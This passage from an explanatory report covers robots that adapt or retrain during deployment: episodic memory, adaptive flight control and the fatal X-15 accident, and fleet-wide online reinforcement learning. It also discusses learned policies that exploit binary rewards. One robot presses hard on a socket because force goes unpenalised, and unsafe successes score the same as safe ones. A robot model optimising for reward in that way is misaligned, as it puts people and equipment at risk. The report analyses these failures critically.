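Robots can also store records of particular events. Wang and colleagues describe designs that keep important camera frames, short written notes or compressed descriptions of events. Their own system uses fast weights only for what these records leave out. Adding fast weights this way improved progress on real tasks by 10% to 26.5%.

*Zeva* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026), from Tsinghua University and the company Z-Trans AI, describes a system that records the effects of a robot's actions. A network encodes each short run of actions together with the change that followed in the camera image. One memory holds the latest records and empties after every attempt. A second keeps records from earlier attempts with the same objects in the same positions. As the robot works, Zeva retrieves records from similar stages of the task and supplies them to a frozen policy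 as extra input. If the gripper closed short of a test tube on the first attempt, the policy can take that into account on the second.

The paper reports that success on simulated kitchen tasks rose from 26% to 73% as the robot gained experience, with no retraining. This rate is cumulative over 100 fixed set-ups, with each counted as solved once any attempt at it has succeeded. It therefore can't fall, and it would rise even if the robot remembered nothing. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, the rate would reach 1 − 0.74⁴, or about 70%, after four attempts.

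The four reported figures are 26%, 45%, 70% and 73%. If each attempt had an independent 26% chance of success, they would be 26%, 45%, 59% and 70%. A robot without memory might do worse than that, because real retries are not independent and a policy that fails on a difficult set-up will probably fail there again. The paper doesn't test the same policy retrying with its memory turned off, which would settle the question. It is also inconsistent about the number of attempts, since the introduction refers to four but the results section describes the four points as selected milestones, not consecutive attempts. If the robot had more than four tries, chance could account for even more of the rise.

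Better evidence comes from tests of a real two-armed robot in a chemistry laboratory, with 20 trials on each of five tasks, such as picking up a test tube or pouring water. Zeva averaged 78%. Without its memory of earlier attempts it averaged 65%, and without either memory 42%. Comparing 78% with 42% exaggerates the benefit, because the underlying model, trained on the same task data without Zeva, averaged 63%. A policy built to use memory seems to do worse without it than one that never had it. The fairest estimate of Zeva's benefit is therefore about 15 percentage points, which is useful but much less than a jump from 26% to 73% suggests.

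### How far advance testing can go

Restarting any of these robots, or clearing its memory if it has one, returns it to the state its developers tested. If an adapted robot starts behaving oddly, its operator can quickly undo the adaptation without an engineer.

However, what the robot does now depends on its history as well as its situation, so testers have to cover histories too. With RMA, they could feed the policy many values of its eight-number summary and see how it responds. That isn't practical with RoboTTT, whose sixteen added layers have roughly ten million parameters each. Testers can only run the robot through plausible sequences of events and hope they have included the important ones.

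Adaptation is also reliable only within the range of conditions that training covered. RMA's training used friction coefficients from 0.05 to 4.5, and its simulated tests went only slightly beyond that range. The 12-kilogram loads and LocoFormer's walk on shortened legs show that a policy can sometimes adapt to conditions far outside its training range, but nobody could have relied on that beforehand. RMA sometimes failed when the robot dropped suddenly on stairs or when rocks blocked several legs at once.

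For RoboTTT, this range includes the length of a run. Versions trained on short sequences did worse, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to fast weights that kept updating for far longer than they had in training. The longest training sequences had 8,000 timesteps, or a little over four minutes, while an eight-hour shift without a reset would have 864,000.

A robot also has to experience a change before it can adapt to it. A robot running RMA has to slip before it can detect oil, and one running LocoFormer sometimes has to fall. This may be acceptable for a 12-kilogram robot on a mattress but not for a humanoid carrying a pan of hot water. Kumar and colleagues limited their tests to protect their robot, stopping after two trials if a method failed badly at a task.

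How long a mistaken estimate can last depends on the type of memory. RMA keeps only the last half-second of readings, so a bad reading soon drops out. An error in RoboTTT's fast weights can persist until later updates correct it or somebody restarts the run. An error in a memory that survives restarts can last for months.

When Chen and colleagues replaced the records that Zeva retrieved with random ones from other tasks, success at picking up a test tube fell from 100% to 55%, and at pouring water from 80% to 45%. The wrong records did more harm than removing the memory of earlier attempts, which lowered success only to 85% and 70%. The policy's weights were the same with the right and wrong records, so a check of the software version would not have detected the change.

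Zeva clears its memory before each new set-up, which limits the damage. But a laboratory that bought such a robot would have good reason to keep the memory, since otherwise the robot would have to relearn how to handle the same awkward test tube every morning. If laboratories kept the memory, two robots with identical weights would gradually diverge in behavior. A safety test on one would apply to the other only if they also had the same memory, so the owner would need to save a copy of the memory with each test result and be able to restore it.

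## Self-adjusting controllers and the X-15 accident

In the 1950s, engineers wanted autopilots for aircraft that flew at very different speeds and heights. No single setting suited the whole flight, because a tail movement that barely turns an aircraft in thin air can overstress it in thick air. Their solution was adaptive control, in which the controller measures how well the machine is responding and adjusts its own settings during operation to improve the response. Adaptive control is the oldest form of online updating, and an early version played a part in a pilot's death.

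### The MIT rule

Many adaptive controllers contain a reference model, a formula for how the machine ought to respond to a command. The controller subtracts the desired response y_m from the actual response y, which gives the error e. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the best-known early method of shrinking this error to work on aircraft that Whitaker and colleagues published in 1958. Their "MIT rule" changes a setting θ at the rate

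dθ/dt = −η e (∂e/∂θ).

Here η sets the speed of adjustment, and ∂e/∂θ is how much the error changes when the setting rises slightly. If the error is positive and a higher setting would increase it, the rule lowers the setting. *Regret Analysis* (2025) points out that this is gradient descent, which is also used to train neural networks.

Take a machine whose response is k times the command it receives. The command is θ times the pilot's input r, and the response should equal the input. Then

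y = kθr, e = (kθ − 1)r, ∂e/∂θ = kr.

The controller has to adapt because the designer doesn't know k. A common solution is to assume k is positive and absorb its size into η, which gives dθ/dt = −η e r.

Suppose k is 2, r is 1, and the controller updates in steps with η at 0.1. If the setting starts at 1, the response is 2, twice what the pilot wanted. The error is 1, so the setting falls to 0.9. The next error is 0.8, and the setting falls to 0.82. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the setting settles at 0.5, where the response equals the input.

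Now suppose an unexpected event turns k into −2, so that the machine moves the opposite way and the right setting becomes −0.5. At the old setting of 0.5, the response is −1 and the error is −2. The rule raises the setting to 0.7, as it would if the response were too weak, and the response becomes −1.4. Each further step makes the error a fifth larger. After ten steps the setting is about 5.7, and the machine moves more than eleven times as far as the pilot asked, in the wrong direction. If the setting had stayed at 0.5, the machine would still have moved the wrong way, but only as far as the pilot asked.

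The rule can also fail without a reversal. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain that it can become unstable if there is enough lag between measuring the error and adjusting the setting. In the example with k at 2, a lag of eight steps is enough to make the setting overshoot 0.5, come back too far, and swing more widely each time.

### How the MH-96 set its gain

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to an altitude of about 14 kilometres and dropped. Between 1959 and 1968, NASA and the US Air Force flew three X-15s a total of 199 times, reaching altitudes as high as 108 kilometres and speeds of more than six times the speed of sound. The third aircraft had an adaptive control system, Honeywell's MH-96, which adjusted the gain, or how far the control surfaces move for a given error in the aircraft's rate of rotation. Near the top of a flight, the surfaces have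 almost no air to push against, so the gain should be high. The gain has to fall quickly on the way down, or the controller will overcorrect and make the aircraft oscillate.

The MH-96 did not use the MIT rule. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), it raised the gain until the control loop was on the verge of instability, then tried to hold it there. A filter picked out oscillations in the control signal at the frequency where instability would first appear. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, write the quantity that drove the adjustment as

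s = |filtered control signal| − threshold.

The system lowered the gain when s was positive and raised it when s was negative. It did this without measuring speed or height, and its designers didn't need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics. But it left a safety margin that Thompson and Welsh (1970), in *Flight Test Experience with Adaptive Control Systems*, describe as nearly zero by design.

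The system worked well for most of its 65 flights. Pilots rated the aircraft clearly better than the other two X-15s outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, and about equal to them elsewhere. When engineers coated one tail surface with about a centimetre of experimental heat shielding, the handling did not change.

The filter responded to any oscillation at the right frequency, whatever the cause, so turbulence, structural vibration, electrical noise and the pilot's own stick movements could all lower the gain unnecessarily. This was usually harmless, because the aircraft still handled acceptably at minimum gain. The opposite mistake was more dangerous. A large, slow signal could drive the electronics to their limit and mask the small oscillations the filter was meant to detect. The gain would then rise even though the aircraft was already becoming unstable. NASA describes two flights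 on which this briefly left the pilot without roll control.

### The flight of 15 November 1967

Major Michael Adams was on his seventh X-15 flight when the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, a minute after launch and at an altitude of about 27 kilometres. According to the timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, the arcing disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes.

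According to Thompson and Welsh, the noise repeatedly drove down the adaptive system's gain. This would have mattered little in the atmosphere, but at high altitude the X-15 steered with small rocket thrusters. The MH-96 armed them when the average gain reached the 90% level and disarmed them when it fell to 60%. Because the noise held the gain down, the thrusters were off for most of the flight's unpowered arc, and nothing in the cockpit indicated this. By bad luck, they had just come back on each time Adams was due to perform a manoeuvre, so the aircraft responded normally.

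Before the first flight, engineers had found a version of this problem in which sharp stick movements lowered the gain enough to turn the thrusters off. They added a filter and changed the switching logic to tolerate brief dips in gain, but electrical noise later caused the problem again.

The aircraft drifted off course, and at its peak of 81 kilometres it was pointing 15 degrees to the right. Adams switched to a separate stick that worked the thrusters directly. He then apparently misread an attitude display that had two modes, and turned the aircraft further off course. At about 73 kilometres it was flying sideways, and it went into a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

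During the spin, all the gains reached their maximum because Adams's large commands and the fast rotation masked the signals that normally reduced the gains. A circuit meant to detect a broken gyroscope also wrongly registered the rapid rotation as a fault and disconnected the yaw damping.

The aircraft nevertheless came out of the spin at about 36 kilometres, upside down and diving. According to *Michael J. Adams*, NASA's biography of the pilot, Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing. Seven seconds later the tail surfaces began swinging back and forth through 20 degrees at their top speed of 26 degrees per second. The gain should have been falling as the air got thicker, but the large signals in the control loop prevented the gain changer from reducing it. The same surfaces controlled both pitch and roll, and Adams lost control of both. The forces on the aircraft passed 15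 g, and it started to break up 17 seconds after the oscillation began.

### How much of the blame belongs to the MH-96

The official accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread display and possibly vertigo, and the break-up to the MH-96. Barshi and colleagues agree about the break-up but put more weight on what happened before Adams made any mistake. Managers had not required environmental testing of the probe, because they did not class it as critical to the flight. Ground controllers kept telling Adams he was in "real good shape", even though they were receiving erratic data and he had reported malfunction lights and the loss of two dampers. Barshi and colleagues think the controllers could very likely have saved the aircraft by aborting the mission at those signs. They also find no evidence that disorientation affected how Adams flew the climb or the experimental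 manoeuvres. Orr, Statler and Barshi likewise stress in *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (2014) how power, control and instrument failures shaped the pilot's decisions.

The adaptive system contributed to the accident twice. It turned electrical noise into a loss of thrusters, and it later held the gain at a level that destroyed the aircraft, which had already recovered from its spin. Thompson and Welsh note that faster actuators, or separate surfaces for pitch and roll, would have prevented the second failure. They conclude that adaptation alone can't be blamed for the crash, but that "the adaptive feature cannot be absolved", since it was supposed to work despite such design compromises. This seems fair, because an X-15 with fixed gains could have entered the same spin, but its gains could not have risen to a dangerous level during the descent.

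*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only aerospace flight accident to have killed crew aboard a vehicle with adaptive flight control. One accident is little evidence of how often such systems fail. But it shows that a short-lived change in a controller can be fatal, since the gains that broke the aircraft had risen during a spin that began less than a minute earlier.

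### What the stability proofs assume

The MH-96 had passed many tests, but nobody had proved that it would remain stable. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky describe how researchers shifted their focus from improving performance to stability.

Their main tool was a method named after the Russian mathematician Lyapunov. The idea is to find a quantity V, rather like energy, that is never negative and that the adaptation can never increase. It works on the earlier example if the response takes time to build up, as it does in a real machine:

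dy/dt = −y + kθr, dy_m/dt = −y_m + r.

Subtracting one equation from the other gives de/dt = −e + k(θ − 1/k)r. Keep the update rule dθ/dt = −η e r, and let

V = e² + (k/η)(θ − 1/k)².

The first term measures the error in the response, and the second measures how far the setting is from its correct value of 1/k. In the derivative of V, the terms containing r cancel, leaving dV/dt = −2e². V therefore can't rise, so the error and the setting both stay bounded.

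The proof works only if k is positive. A negative k makes the second term negative, so the setting can grow without limit while V falls. The proof also assumes that k stays constant, the lag has exactly this form and nothing else disturbs the machine. Even then, it guarantees a good response, but not a correct setting. If the pilot stops giving commands, the error shrinks to zero whatever the setting is, and a wrong value may show up only at the next large command. Theorists later worked out which inputs vary enough for a controller to learn the true values.

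Full proofs for the main kinds of adaptive controller did not come until the end of the 1970s, and they held only under ideal conditions, according to the textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024). Annaswamy and Fradkov cite 1982 work by Rohrs and colleagues, which found that neither the older gradient rules nor the rules with stability proofs could ensure robustness to outside disturbances and unmodelled dynamics. Unmodelled dynamics are real behaviour that the designer's equations leave out, such as a tail that bends or an actuator that responds slowly.

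The worked example helps explain why a small omission can do so much damage. A bending tail or slow actuator delays the response, and the delay takes up a larger part of each cycle as the input oscillates faster. At some frequency the delay reaches half a cycle, so the machine moves down when the command moves up. This affects the update rule as if k had changed sign, and the setting can start to climb even though k is still 2.

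The X-15's engineers had run into a practical version of this problem. The aircraft's tail surfaces could resonate, so the MH-96 controller needed a filter to avoid shaking them. The filter added lag, which caused new oscillations, and the engineers had to lower the whole range of permitted gains to reach an acceptable compromise.

Researchers responded to the 1982 result partly by restricting what the adaptation could do. Dydek and colleagues designed a new controller for the X-15 with a term that pulls its settings back when they grow too large. In the worked example, a cap of 1 on the setting would limit the backward response to twice the pilot's input, but the machine would still move the wrong way. A safety filter, which checks each command separately, is another kind of restriction. The update rule in Dydek's controller also uses the sign of the control surfaces' effect, which the designer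 has to supply, so the controller's proof doesn't cover an unexpected reversal of that sign.

Dydek and colleagues then tested the old and new controllers in simulation. Eighty seconds into the flight, they cut the effectiveness of one of the two tail surfaces by 80%. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted off course, dived and spun, much as the real one had. It completed the flight almost as well as an undamaged aircraft when it used the new controller. They conclude that with such a controller every X-15 flight would have ended safely.

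The simulation doesn't support such a strong conclusion. The 80% loss was an assumption, and Thompson and Welsh's flight record shows that noise lowered the gains and disarmed the thrusters, which the simulated aircraft doesn't have. The new controller also used more measurements and had a well-designed conventional controller underneath, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better adaptation. Its proof allowed for limits on how far the control surfaces could move but not how fast, and in the real accident they had also reached their maximum speed. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) extended the guarantees to hard limits on speed.

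### Neural-Fly and the link with machine learning

Adaptive control has since returned to aircraft in safer forms. Edwards Air Force Base's *X-15 in flight* mentions that the US Air Force Test Pilot School validated a much more robust controller from the University of Illinois. There are also published figures for small drones, and a drone design that combines adaptive control with a neural network.

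*Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds* (2022) starts from the observation that the air's effects on a drone have a common structure in all winds, and that only a small part differs from one wind to another. The researchers trained a network on just 12 minutes of flight data to produce a set of basic patterns φ₁ to φₙ. In flight, the controller estimates the force of the air by mixing them:

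force = a₁φ₁(x) + a₂φ₂(x) + … + aₙφₙ(x).

Here x is the drone's current state. The network stays frozen, and the controller updates only the few coefficients a₁ to aₙ online.

In a wind tunnel at the California Institute of Technology, the drone flew in winds of up to 43.6 kilometres per hour and kept much closer to its intended path than it did with the best existing nonlinear and adaptive controllers. Because the coefficients enter the formula in a simple way, the researchers could prove exponential stability, which means that errors die away at a guaranteed rate and a limited disturbance causes only a limited error. The proof depends on the frozen patterns representing the real force reasonably well. A broken propeller, for example, might produce forces that no mixture of them fits.

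Online learning, the machine-learning theory of systems that update as they go, offers different guarantees. The usual aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total loss over a run compared with that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Regret Analysis* explains that proving that signals stay within bounds is not the first concern. The average loss can therefore stay low even if one step is disastrous, such as the moment an aircraft breaks up. Over 10,000 steps, a single step with a loss of 100 adds only 0.01 to the average.

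## Robots that update their model while they work

Neural-Fly adjusts a few coefficients in flight but keeps its neural network fixed. Other robots retrain their networks while in use, by reinforcement learning or by copying people's corrections. This is online updating because the new weights remain after the episode ends. It can give a robot skills that its original training did not include.

### A robot that learned to walk in an hour

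In *DayDreamer* (2022), Wu, Escontrela and colleagues laid a Unitree A1, the type of four-legged robot that Kumar and colleagues used for RMA, on its back and had it learn to walk from scratch, without a simulator or demonstrations. Its sensor readings and movements went into a replay buffer, the store of past experience from which a learning algorithm draws its training examples. The training program used this data to build a world model, a network that predicts what will happen if the robot moves in a particular way. It then trained the policy on those predictions, 16 steps at a time. A few seconds of real movement could therefore supply material for thousands of imagined attempts.

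The robot rolled onto its feet within five minutes, stood up about twenty minutes later, and was walking after about an hour. The researchers then started knocking it over with a large pole. Within ten minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to roll back onto its feet quickly after hard ones. These results come from a single training run, so the times could be quite different on another attempt.

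Ten minutes is slow compared with the second or so that RMA takes to respond to a slippery floor. But RMA can only draw on responses it learned in simulation, whereas this robot had no experience of being pushed until the researchers pushed it.

Retraining was slower still for a robot arm that learned from camera images. The arm stood near large windows, and the researchers trained it after sunset to keep the lighting constant. At sunrise, strong sunlight fell across the scene and the arm's performance collapsed. It recovered after about five hours of further training and then did better than before. A factory would probably block the sunlight rather than retrain the arm.

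Wu and colleagues also had to protect the hardware from damage during learning. They filtered out rapid motor commands and moved the walking robot by hand when it reached the edge of its training area.

### Practising the last millimetre

Few developers would now start from scratch, because a vision-language-action model can already do much of the job. According to the lecture slides for Stanford's *RL for Robot Foundation Models*, such models often level off at around 80% success when trained only by imitation, while robots often need 99% or more to work unsupervised. Reinforcement learning could close the gap, but updating billions of weights after every few attempts takes a lot of time and computing power.

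Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, get round this by freezing the large model and training a small network to edit its actions. The researchers, at Physical Intelligence, first tuned the large model on one to ten hours of demonstrations of each task. They also trained an add-on that compresses the model's internal signals into a short list of numbers, the RL token. Two small networks then learn during practice. The critic estimates the value of an action, and the actor chooses the action. The actor receives the large model's proposed chunk of movements, ã, and outputs an edited chunk, a. Training adjusts the actor to reduce

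L = −Q(x, a) + β ‖a − ã‖².

Here x is the RL token together with readings from the robot's joints, Q is the critic's estimate, and β sets the penalty for departing from the large model's proposed movements. Training therefore steers the actor toward better movements that stay close to the proposed ones.

The researchers tested the method on driving a screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in a charger and an Ethernet cable. Practice took 400 to 1,000 episodes per task and produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. Those times exclude resets and other overhead; on the Ethernet task, five minutes of data took about 40 minutes to collect. Success on a difficult screw task rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot completed the hardest part of some tasks up to three times faster.

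Both links to the large model helped. Removing the penalty β caused the largest drop in performance of any change the researchers tried. When the actor couldn't see the proposed chunk, it eventually did as well on the Ethernet task but failed considerably more often during learning. Two methods with the same final success rate can therefore lead to very different numbers of mistakes in a workplace while the robot learns.

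The robot also found a technique that none of its teachers had shown it. The original model would approach the Ethernet port, back off and try again. After practice, the robot pushed the connector in with one continuous motion and, if it caught, kept pushing and wiggled it. Half of its insertions were faster than every human demonstration. But the reward only recorded whether the connector went in, so it did not penalize the robot for pressing hard on the socket.

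A human operator decided when to hand control from the large model to the actor, could take over if something went wrong, and judged whether each attempt had succeeded.

### One episode's trip to the cloud and back

Each robot in a fleet can benefit from the others' practice. *SOP* (2026) describes a system from the Chinese robot maker AGIBOT in which ten two-armed robots shared one policy while they restocked shelves, folded laundry and assembled boxes.

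Suppose one of these robots is folding a shirt and keeps missing the sleeve. A supervisor intervenes by taking control and guiding the gripper to the right place. The robot stores the camera images and movements locally until the episode ends, then uploads the whole episode, including the correction. The training program in the cloud receives a message that new data has arrived, adds the episode to the shared buffer, and updates the policy using examples drawn from the buffer. It publishes new weights every 25 training steps, and all ten robots download them, typically within seconds to tens of seconds. The next robot to fold a shirt may already be using a policy trained on the correction.

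A robot switches to the new weights only between episodes. If it switched halfway through, the recording would mix the behaviour of two policies, and the training program could not attribute the outcome to either one. As a result, robots in the middle of long tasks may be running older weights than other robots.

Training only on the latest episodes could make the policy forget other skills, so the program mixes them with older human demonstrations. Each task gets an equal share of the training examples. Within a task, the share drawn from new episodes is

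p = exp(α·l_new) / [exp(α·l_new) + exp(l_old)].

Here l_new and l_old are the policy's average errors on new and old data over the last 200 training steps, and α is a number above 1 that favours new data. If the policy predicts recent corrections badly, more of its training examples are drawn from them. The program keeps p between 0.2 and 0.8, so old demonstrations make up at least a fifth of the examples for each task.

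The best results came from combining this system with HG-DAgger, a method in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail and the policy learns to copy the correction. After three hours, the shared policy succeeded in 94% of restocking trials, 96% of laundry trials and 98% of box trials. Correcting the robot's mistakes also raised success far more per hour than recording more demonstrations. For a model that began with half the usual training data, 80 more hours of demonstrations raised success from 57.6% to 61.2%, while three hours of online learning raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%.

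A smaller experiment on restocking varied the number of robots. The last column shows the time each fleet took to reach 80% success, multiplied by its number of robots.

| Robots | Success after 3 hours | Minutes to reach 80% | Robot-hours to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.5% | 173.6 | 2.9 |
| 2 | 88.7% | 126.5 | 4.2 |
| 4 | 92.5% | 71.7 | 4.8 |

The paper calls this scaling near-linear, which seems to overstate it. Four robots learned 2.4 times as fast as one, so they used about 65% more total robot time to reach the same level. Their final policy was better, though, perhaps because experience from several workstations is more varied.

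The trained robots also folded laundry and assembled boxes for more than 36 hours without getting worse. This is good evidence that they can keep working, but those hours were part of an evaluation, and the standard learning runs lasted only three hours. *SOP* leaves open whether a fleet could keep learning new skills this way without losing old ones.

### How Learning While Deploying scores an action

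HG-DAgger learns from what people do. A robot fleet also produces many unaided attempts, some of which fail, and imitation can't make much use of those. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces LWD, which is built on the SOP system and uses reinforcement learning to learn from all of these attempts.

The reward r is 1 when an episode ends in success and 0 at every other step. Some of the tasks last five minutes, which at 30 actions a second is 9,000 steps with no feedback until the end, so the discount factor γ must be very close to 1. Success at the end of a five-minute task is worth about 0.41 at the start if γ is 0.9999, but practically nothing if γ is 0.99.

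To judge an action long before the end, LWD trains a critic, Q(s, a). Here s is the situation, consisting of what the robot senses and its instruction, and a is a chunk of H = 30 actions, or one second of movement. During online learning, training moves Q(s, a) towards the target

y = R + γᴴ · q_τ(s′).

R is the reward collected during the chunk, s′ is the situation one chunk later, and q_τ(s′) estimates how good that situation is. Lifting the teapot gets a high score if it leads to a promising situation.

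The difficult part is estimating how promising a situation is. One option is to average the scores of the actions that robots and people have taken there, but many of those actions were mistakes that a good policy would avoid. Another is to search for the action with the highest score, which is risky because the critic can badly overrate an action that nobody has tried.

LWD takes a high quantile of the scores of recorded actions. Another network predicts how those scores are distributed in each situation, and q_τ is the score that a fraction τ of them do not exceed. If ten recorded actions score 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.43, but the quantile at τ = 0.9 is 0.8. Using a high quantile assumes that the robot will soon act about as well as the best recorded attempts, but not that it can do something no recorded attempt has achieved.

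A high quantile can still be too optimistic if the scores are mostly guesswork. LWD therefore reduces τ when the predicted distribution is spread out:

τ = τ_base − 0.3 · h,

where h runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for none, and fixed limits stop τ going too high or too low. The researchers set τ_base to 0.6 for the initial training on old data and 0.9 for online learning. In tests on the long tasks, this approach scored 0.91, against 0.78 for a version that predicted a single number for each situation.

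The critic then has to change the policy. LWD aims for a new policy π* of the form

π*(a | s) ∝ π_β(a | s) · exp(Q(s, a) / λ).

π_β is a fixed copy of the policy after imitation learning, and λ controls how strongly the critic's scores count. Actions with high scores become more likely, but an action that the imitation policy would almost never take remains unlikely. The researchers set λ to 2. By this formula, an action scored 1 gains only about 65% in relative odds over an action scored 0. Small shifts like this can add up over the hundreds of chunks in a long task.

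During online learning, the vision-language backbone, which interprets the images and the instruction, stays frozen. Only the network that generates movements, which has roughly 300 million weights, changes. Freezing the backbone makes updates faster and protects what the model has already learned about objects and words. The critic also keeps learning, but it stays in the cloud, and the robots receive only the policy.

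### Sixteen robots for four hours

Wang and colleagues first trained the policy on 652.5 hours of recorded data. About a third of the data came from unsuccessful attempts, and much of that third came from operators who deliberately explored ways for the task to go wrong. The policy then ran on 16 two-armed robots for four hours of online learning, which produced about 60 robot-hours of experience. Four robots restocked groceries in four settings. The other twelve worked in groups of three to make tea, fruit juice or cocktails, or to pack shoes.

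Half of the training examples came from the new experience and half from the old data. The training program sent out a new policy every 50 training steps. In a separate eight-hour run, a finished episode typically took 41 seconds to become available for training, and a new policy took 38 seconds to reach a robot.

| Method | Average over eight tasks | Average over four long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.76 | 0.68 |
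| HG-DAgger | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| RECAP | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| LWD, old data only | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| LWD, with online learning | 0.95 | 0.91 |

RECAP collects a large batch of experience before each retraining. It had about 120 robot-hours of new experience, twice as much as LWD, although the researchers had to adapt it for eight tasks at once. The last two rows give the most informative comparison, because online learning started from the policy trained on old data. Online learning made little difference to restocking, where scores were already near the maximum, but it raised the average on long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91. It seems that a few hours of shared practice can substantially improve a policy that is already good.

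The 0.91 is the average score per step, not the share of long tasks the robots completed. Human evaluators gave each step 1 point for success, half a point for a minor flaw or a single retry, and nothing for failure. Long tasks have five to eight steps. If each step could only pass or fail, with an independent 91% chance of passing, a robot would complete about 62% of five-step tasks and 47% of eight-step tasks.

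The word "deployment" also needs some qualification, because the robots in AGIBOT's experiment were a research fleet. Staff watched them, took over when they judged it necessary and scored the results. This puts the fleet at L0 on the L0 to L5 scale. AGIBOT's announcement, *Learning while Deploying* (2026), opens with an imagined robot in a customer's kitchen, where the counter is slightly higher than in the lab and the cocktail shaker is transparent. These results don't show that a robot could improve in a kitchen with only its owner present.

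In the later *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), up to 96 robots improved a shared policy without new human demonstrations or corrections. When an attempt fails, the system takes up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searches successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains the policy more often on what the successful robots did in those moments. On a phone-packaging task with 120 trials per policy, failures fell from 25 to 2, raising the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%. The tests used two robots that had not contributed any training data, so the policy had not merely adapted to the quirks of particular machines. People still trained the initial policy, marked each attempt as a success or failure, and reset the scene afterward.

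When robots share one policy, an error in it affects the whole fleet. LWD's published procedure sends out the newest policy on a schedule without testing it first, so a bad update could reach all 16 robots in about a minute. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026) describes ROBO-COP, a system that adopts a new policy only after checking that it has improved the skills it was trained for. Success on held-out tests of three real tasks rose from 38.3% to 50.0%. The check makes updates slower and more expensive, and it could miss damage to skills that were not part of the update.

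### What a reward of 1 or 0 leaves out

Each of these fleets, like the robots in the RL token experiments, depends on somebody marking attempts as successes or failures. This is a sensible way to measure whether a robot can do a job, but it is a poor description of what people want from one. *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), a safety benchmark, separates four outcomes that a binary reward reduces to two. For a robot making tea, they might be:

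| Outcome | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Safe success | It serves the tea | 1 |
| Unsafe success | It serves the tea after splashing boiling water near someone's hand | 1 |
| Safe failure | Time runs out with the pot still on the table | 0 |
| Unsafe failure | It drops the full pot on someone's foot | 0 |

LWD's reward gives a harmless timeout and a serious accident the same score. Suppose a careful way of pouring succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise times out, while a rough way succeeds 92% of the time and otherwise scalds somebody. If both take equally long, the rough way earns more reward on average.

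Discounting adds some pressure to finish quickly. LWD finished long tasks about 24 seconds (roughly 710 actions) sooner on average than the imitation policy. With γ at 0.9999, that increases the reward for a success by about 7%. A method that succeeds 91% of the time would then outscore one that succeeds 97% of the time but takes 24 seconds longer. The researchers attribute LWD's time saving to fewer hesitations and retries, which is plausible and mostly an improvement. But some hesitations serve a purpose, and the reward doesn't distinguish them from needless ones.

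Human intervention prevents accidents during training, but it can also teach the robot the wrong thing. If a robot tips a kettle towards the edge of the table, and a person takes over and finishes making the tea, the episode still gets a 1. The critic scores the robot's move by the situation it led to, and the recorded actions in that situation include the person's rescue. The policy could therefore learn that tipping the kettle is acceptable, even though that is true only when somebody is there to catch it. Wang and colleagues looked only one chunk ahead during online learning because they suspect that a related mixing of human and robot actions made looking many chunks ahead less effective. This doesn't solve the kettle problem, because the rescue can begin in the next chunk.

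Unsafe successes are common enough for this to matter. *SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) checked simulated episodes for violations such as pressing with more than 200 newtons, pushing a bystander object more than 5 millimetres or tilting a carried object more than 15 degrees. In kitchen tasks, 38% to 56% of successful episodes broke at least one applicable rule, depending on the policy. *SafeStage* (2026) reports that 23.9% of all attempts completed the task while violating a safety requirement. Many of these violations would be minor, such as moving a salt shaker by 6 millimetres. The figures also come from other policies, so they don't give the rate for LWD. But they suggest that a buffer of successful episodes may contain many that a robot shouldn't copy. This is a particular concern for the 96-robot method because it trains on the actions in successful attempts.

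Wang and colleagues acknowledge that LWD does not explicitly model safety. Better safety labels would help. When Fan and colleagues used theirs to train one policy further, the share of its episodes without a violation rose from 85.0% to 90.8%. Those labels came from a simulator that reports contact forces and each object's position. A supervisor watching several real robots would have to notice a tilted cup or an excessive push by eye, unless the robots had sensors that could detect such things.

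## Gathering experience first and retraining later

Unsafe movements that a supervisor misses at the time may still be visible in the recordings. Offline retraining gives people time to check the recordings and correct the labels before any policy learns from them. RECAP, the batch method that AGIBOT's researchers compared with LWD, is an example of offline retraining.

### How RECAP sorts good actions from bad ones

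Physical Intelligence developed RECAP for a vision-language-action model called π\*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, *π\*0.6*, 2026). The model first trains on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, covering many tasks and several types of robot. It then practices each new task in one or more rounds. Robots attempt the task, an operator sometimes takes over to correct a mistake, and people mark each attempt as a success or failure. The researchers use all the data for that task to retrain both the policy network and a value network that estimates how well an attempt is going.

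RECAP needs the value model because the outcome of an attempt doesn't show which action caused it. Physical Intelligence's *π\*0.6* (2025), an article on the company's website, gives the example of a robot that struggles to fit a portafilter, the handled basket that holds ground coffee, into an espresso machine. The insertion fails because the robot picked up the portafilter at the wrong angle earlier.

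In RECAP, every step costs the robot one point, and a failed attempt costs a large penalty as well. If an attempt is likely to succeed, the value V of the current situation is therefore roughly minus the number of steps left. The advantage of an action measures how much better or worse things went than the value model expected:

A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(xₜ₊ₙ) − V(xₜ).

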